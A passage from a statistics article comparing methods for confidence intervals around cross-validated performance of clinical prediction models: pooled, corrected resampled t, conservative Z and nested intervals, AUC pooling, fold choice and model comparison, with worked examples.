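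Dividing by the square root of the number of scores causes a different problem when the analyst repeats cross-validation with new random folds. A hundred repeats of ten-fold cross-validation produce 1,000 scores, so the calculated standard error shrinks to about a tenth of its value for one run, even though the number of patients hasn't changed. Measuring how much the average varies between repeats doesn't help either. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) explain in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that this captures only the noise from dividing the same patients in different ways. The uncertainty from having these 200 patients rather than another 200 is usually much larger.

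### The pooled interval

The simplest method works with patients instead of folds. The analyst records each patient's error from the model that did not train on that patient, then calculates

mean error ± 1.96 × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of all n errors. An error is 0 or 1 for accuracy and the patient's squared error for the Brier score. With 160 of 200 patients correct, s is 0.40 and the standard error is 0.028, so the interval for accuracy is 80% ± 5.5 points.

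This interval failed in the simulation with 1,000 predictors, but it has a mathematical justification, which Alexandre Bayle and three colleagues published in 2020. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2026) restates it. If replacing one training patient barely changes the model's errors, the interval has the right coverage in large samples for the average performance of the ten models fitted in that run. It does not account for the fact that another sample would have produced ten different models.

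The effect of that omission depends on the model and the measure. O'Connell and Speiser show that the omitted part becomes negligible in large samples when the analyst fits the model by minimizing the same smooth loss used to evaluate it, as in logistic regression scored by log loss. In one of their simulations, which scored a different type of model by the Brier score, the omitted part made up 45% of the main term of the variance, so a standard error without it would be about a quarter too small.

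### The corrected resampled t interval

Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed two estimates of variance that allow for the choice of training set. The better known, the corrected resampled t interval, uses repeated random splits instead of folds:

1. Split the patients at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing, fit the model and record its score.
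2. Repeat this J times, and calculate the mean and standard deviation, s, of the J scores.
3. Multiply s² by 1/J + n₂/n₁, where n₂ and n₁ are the numbers of test and training patients, and take the square root to get the standard error.
4. Multiply the standard error by the critical value of the t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose 25 splits give a mean accuracy of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The critical value is 2.064. Treating the scores as independent gives an interval half-width of 2.064 × 0.06 × √(1/25) = 0.025. The correction raises the variance factor from 1/25 to 1/25 + 1/9, or 0.151, and the interval becomes 0.80 ± 0.048, nearly twice as wide.

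With 1,000 splits and the same standard deviation, the uncorrected interval would shrink to ±0.004, but the corrected one only to ±0.039, because the 1/9 does not depend on the number of splits.

The extra term comes from the formula for correlated scores. The observed variance s² estimates (1 − ρ)σ², so the variance of the mean is s²[1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)]. Nadeau and Bengio assume that ρ, the correlation between the scores from two splits, equals the share of patients used for testing. When this share is 0.1, ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1/9. This assumption is a rule of thumb, and O'Connell and Speiser show that when it fails, the interval can be too wide or too narrow.

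Their other proposal, the conservative Z interval, avoids guessing the correlation. The analyst divides the patients into halves, runs the repeated splits separately in each half, and squares the difference between the two averages. The halves have no patients in common, so the difference reflects how much results vary between samples. The analyst repeats this with new halves and estimates the variance as the average squared difference divided by two. This estimate tends to be too large because each half has fewer patients than the full dataset.

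### The nested interval

Bates and colleagues estimate the error of cross-validation by running it on part of the data and checking the result against patients it did not use. With five folds, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set one fold aside and run cross-validation on the other four.
2. Train a model on all four folds together and test it on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between the cross-validated error from step 1 and the test error from step 2.
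4. Subtract the part of this squared difference that comes from chance in the test fold, which is the variance of the patients' errors there divided by their number.
5. Do this for every fold, repeat the whole process with new random folds, and average the results.

The average estimates the squared error of cross-validation run on four fifths of the patients. Multiplying it by 4/5 adjusts it to the full sample, and the square root of the result is the standard error.

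For the 200 patients, suppose the squared differences average 0.0052. Each test fold has 40 patients, so chance in the test fold accounts for 0.16/40 = 0.0040. The remaining 0.0012, multiplied by 4/5, gives a standard error of 0.031 and an interval of ±6.1 points, compared with ±5.5 from the pooled method. Because the method subtracts one noisy quantity from another, it can produce absurd values, even negative ones. Bates and colleagues therefore keep the standard error between the pooled one and √5 times that value. They also shift the centre of the interval to correct for training on fewer patients.

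### How the methods compare

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tested 13 methods for 95% intervals on 19 data sets, with up to seven learning algorithms. They repeated each experiment 500 times with samples of up to 10,000 records and used another 100,000 records to establish each model's true performance, so each data set needed 5.1 million records. Only one existing data set, from a physics simulation, was large enough, so they generated the other 18 by computer, ten of them modelled on real data.

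They first discarded methods whose average coverage was below 85% or whose intervals were about twice as wide as necessary. After further checks, five methods remained: the pooled, corrected t, conservative Z and nested intervals, and an ordinary interval from a single held-out split.

The pooled interval was narrow but had somewhat low coverage, especially with decision trees. For models that keep improving with more data, its coverage of the final model's performance also fell as samples grew, because the interval narrowed but stayed centred on the performance of models trained on fewer patients. The single split, with 10% of the data held out, averaged about 91% coverage, but its intervals were much wider.

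The other three methods did best, and Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues base their advice on them:

| Sample size | Method | Recommended settings | Models to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100 | Nested | 5 folds, at least 25 repeats | 625 |
| Up to about 100 | Conservative Z | 25 pairs of halves, at least 10 splits | 510 |
| Larger | Corrected t | at least 25 random 90/10 splits | 25 |
| Larger | Conservative Z | 10 pairs of halves, 5 splits | 105 |

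For the larger samples, the conservative Z interval had slightly better coverage than the corrected t and was slightly wider. The nested method did noticeably worse with a neural network when the researchers cut it to three repeats to save computing time. With all the methods, the intervals contained the final model's performance about as often as they contained the average performance of models trained the same way, so a team can use the recommended intervals for either.

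Clinical researchers should be careful about applying these results to rare diseases. In nearly all the classification data sets for which the benchmark lists class shares, the two classes were close to equal in size, and in the most unbalanced one the larger class made up 75%. The benchmark did not test anything like a clinic with 100 patients and a prevalence of 5%, where only five patients are ill. The main results are also for the error rate. The researchers analyzed the Brier score and log loss separately and left out the AUC.

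### Choosing settings and scoring on the same folds

In most machine-learning papers, "nested cross-validation" has an older meaning, which is a way of choosing a model's settings without biasing its score. Bates and colleagues use the term for a way of calculating an interval. A score reported from nested cross-validation usually comes from the older method alone, so it still needs an interval.

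The bias arises when a team tries several settings, picks the one with the best cross-validated score, and reports that score. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each score has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the 20 scores were independent, the best would average about 85%. In practice the scores come from the same patients and tend to rise and fall together, so the excess is smaller. A confidence interval around the winning score would still be centred too high, and a better estimate of the variance would not correct that.

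Nested cross-validation in the older sense avoids this by choosing the settings in an inner round of cross-validation within each training set. The patients in the outer fold, on whom the model is scored, then have no influence on the choice. The outer scores estimate how well the whole procedure works, including the tuning. The chosen settings may differ between outer folds, so the overall result is not an estimate for any one choice of settings.

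All the methods above have to repeat the tuning every time they fit a model. Comparing 20 settings by five-fold cross-validation takes 100 fits, plus one for the final choice, so the corrected t interval with 25 splits needs 2,525 fits and the nested interval with 25 repeats needs 63,125. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found that even the best methods tended to do worse when fitting involved more randomness, which often came from tuning with limited computation, and they call for more research on this.

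### Intervals for a cross-validated AUC

Accuracy and the Brier score are averages over patients, so pooling all the predictions gives the same result as averaging the scores of equal-sized folds. The choice affects the AUC, because the AUC compares patients with one another.

A pooled AUC ranks predictions from different models together. Suppose one fold contains a case with a predicted probability of 0.3 and a control with 0.2, while another fold, scored by a different model, contains a case with 0.6 and a control with 0.5. Each model ranks its own pair correctly, so the average of the two AUCs is 1. After pooling, the control at 0.5 ranks above the case at 0.3, and the AUC is 0.75. The models may rank patients equally well and differ only in that one gives higher probabilities overall.

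Averaging the AUC over folds avoids these comparisons but uses far fewer pairs. The clinic's 50 ill and 950 healthy patients form 47,500 pairs. With ten folds, each containing 5 ill and 95 healthy patients, only 4,750 of those pairs fall within a fold. The analyst should stratify the folds, since the AUC is undefined in a fold without any ill patients.

For the fold-averaged AUC, LeDell and colleagues published an interval in 2015 that works much like DeLong's, except that it compares each patient only with patients in the same fold. O'Connell and Speiser point out that this interval treats each fold's model as fixed. Like the pooled interval for accuracy, it leaves out the variation from retraining, which can make it too narrow or too wide.

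The corrected t interval is an alternative that accounts for retraining. If 25 stratified 90/10 splits of the clinic's patients gave a mean AUC of 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.09, the interval would be 0.85 ± 0.07. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues note that the corrected t and conservative Z methods, unlike the nested method, could in theory be applied to the AUC, but they did not test this.

Analysts sometimes apply DeLong's formula to a pooled AUC as if a single model had made all the predictions. That interval also ignores the variation from retraining, and it is centred on an AUC that may be too low because pooling compares predictions from different models. Rerunning the whole cross-validation on bootstrap samples would capture more of the variation, provided that all copies of a patient stay in the same fold so that no model is tested on a patient it was trained on. The bootstrap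 would not remove the bias from pooling, however, so the fold-averaged AUC is usually the better choice.

### Which way of splitting varies least

O'Connell and Speiser say it is misleading to reason, as many researchers do, that leave-one-out cross-validation gives highly variable results because its training sets are almost identical. They derived an exact formula for the variance of a cross-validated score, based on how each patient affects the score through both their own prediction error and the models they help train.

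The variance has two parts. Sampling variance comes from which patients happen to be in the study, and is the same for every scheme with the same training size. Split noise comes from how those patients are randomly divided. K-fold cross-validation removes the largest source of split noise by testing every patient equally often. With 25 random 90/10 splits, a patient is tested 2.5 times on average, but about 7% of patients are never tested. This uneven testing makes the part of the variance due to patients' own errors 36% larger than with ten-fold cross-validation. The corrected t interval is therefore centred on a slightly noisier estimate than ten folds would give.

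For accuracy, the Brier score and log loss, the number of folds has almost no effect on the variance in large samples. The small differences generally favour leave-one-out, which has no split noise because there is only one way to leave out each patient. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulation with 250 observations, the variance of the Brier score fell steadily from two folds to five, ten and leave-one-out. They also show that, under further conditions, a team with enough compute for 50 fits should run one round of 50 folds instead of five rounds of ten.

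These results assume that adding training patients does not make the score more variable and that patients affect it mostly one at a time. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2025) shows that no number of folds is best for every algorithm: leave-one-out suits one simple learner of linear functions, while a rule that always predicts the majority class does better with few folds. In the earlier example with 10 cases and 10 controls, this majority rule was wrong about all 20 patients under leave-one-out.

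That example also shows why low variance is not enough to justify leave-one-out, because distributional bias can push the AUC estimate far below its true value. O'Connell and Speiser's support for leave-one-out does not cover this case, since their AUC results compare only patients in the same test fold, and a fold of one patient contains no pairs. Leave-one-out is therefore a reasonable choice for the Brier score of a model that changes little when one patient is removed, but a poor choice for the AUC.

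For the AUC, O'Connell and Speiser favour schemes that test every pair of a case and a control. Leave-pair-out holds out one pair at a time, which would take 47,500 fits on the clinic's data. Paired K-fold splits the cases and the controls into K folds each and holds out every combination of one case fold and one control fold, so ten folds of each take 100 fits. Ordinary K-fold tests fewer pairs as the number of folds rises, which adds noise. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulation, the AUC varied less with five folds than with ten.

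A cross-validation scheme with low variance does not guarantee a good confidence interval. In the benchmark, the pooled interval performed noticeably worse on small samples with leave-one-out than with fewer folds. O'Connell and Speiser do not give a practical way to estimate their variance formula for complex models, which they leave to future research.

### Comparing two models

To compare two models, the analyst should train and test both on the same splits and calculate an interval for the difference. Suppose that over 25 random 90/10 splits, model A is more accurate than model B by 2 points on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 3 points. The uncorrected interval, 0.8 to 3.2 points, suggests that A is better. The corrected t interval, −0.4 to 4.4 points, includes zero, so it does not establish that either model is better.

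Comparing two models is often easier than estimating the performance of one, because hard-to-predict patients affect both scores and their effects largely cancel out in the difference. But Bayle and colleagues proved that this cancellation can also make the pooled interval fail. They compared two versions of the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, with slightly different amounts of shrinkage. The interval for either version alone had accurate coverage, but the interval for the difference between them contained the true value far too rarely, even with more data.

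With more data, the two versions become nearly identical, so the difference between their errors on any one patient shrinks. Swapping a single training patient can still change which coefficients one version sets to zero and the other does not. This effect also shrinks, but too slowly for the 2020 theorem, which requires it to become negligible relative to the variation between patients. The relevant ratio grows here at least as fast as the square root of the sample size. For a single lasso, it shrinks towards zero.

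The proof covers regression with a numerical outcome and ideal, normally distributed data, so it does not show how often comparisons between clinical classifiers fail in this way. The danger is greatest when the models are similar, such as two versions of one algorithm with different settings. Teams make many such comparisons when tuning a model. If the choice between two similar models matters, it is safer to finish both and test them on new patients. The paired interval for a held-out test set then applies, because neither model changes during the test.
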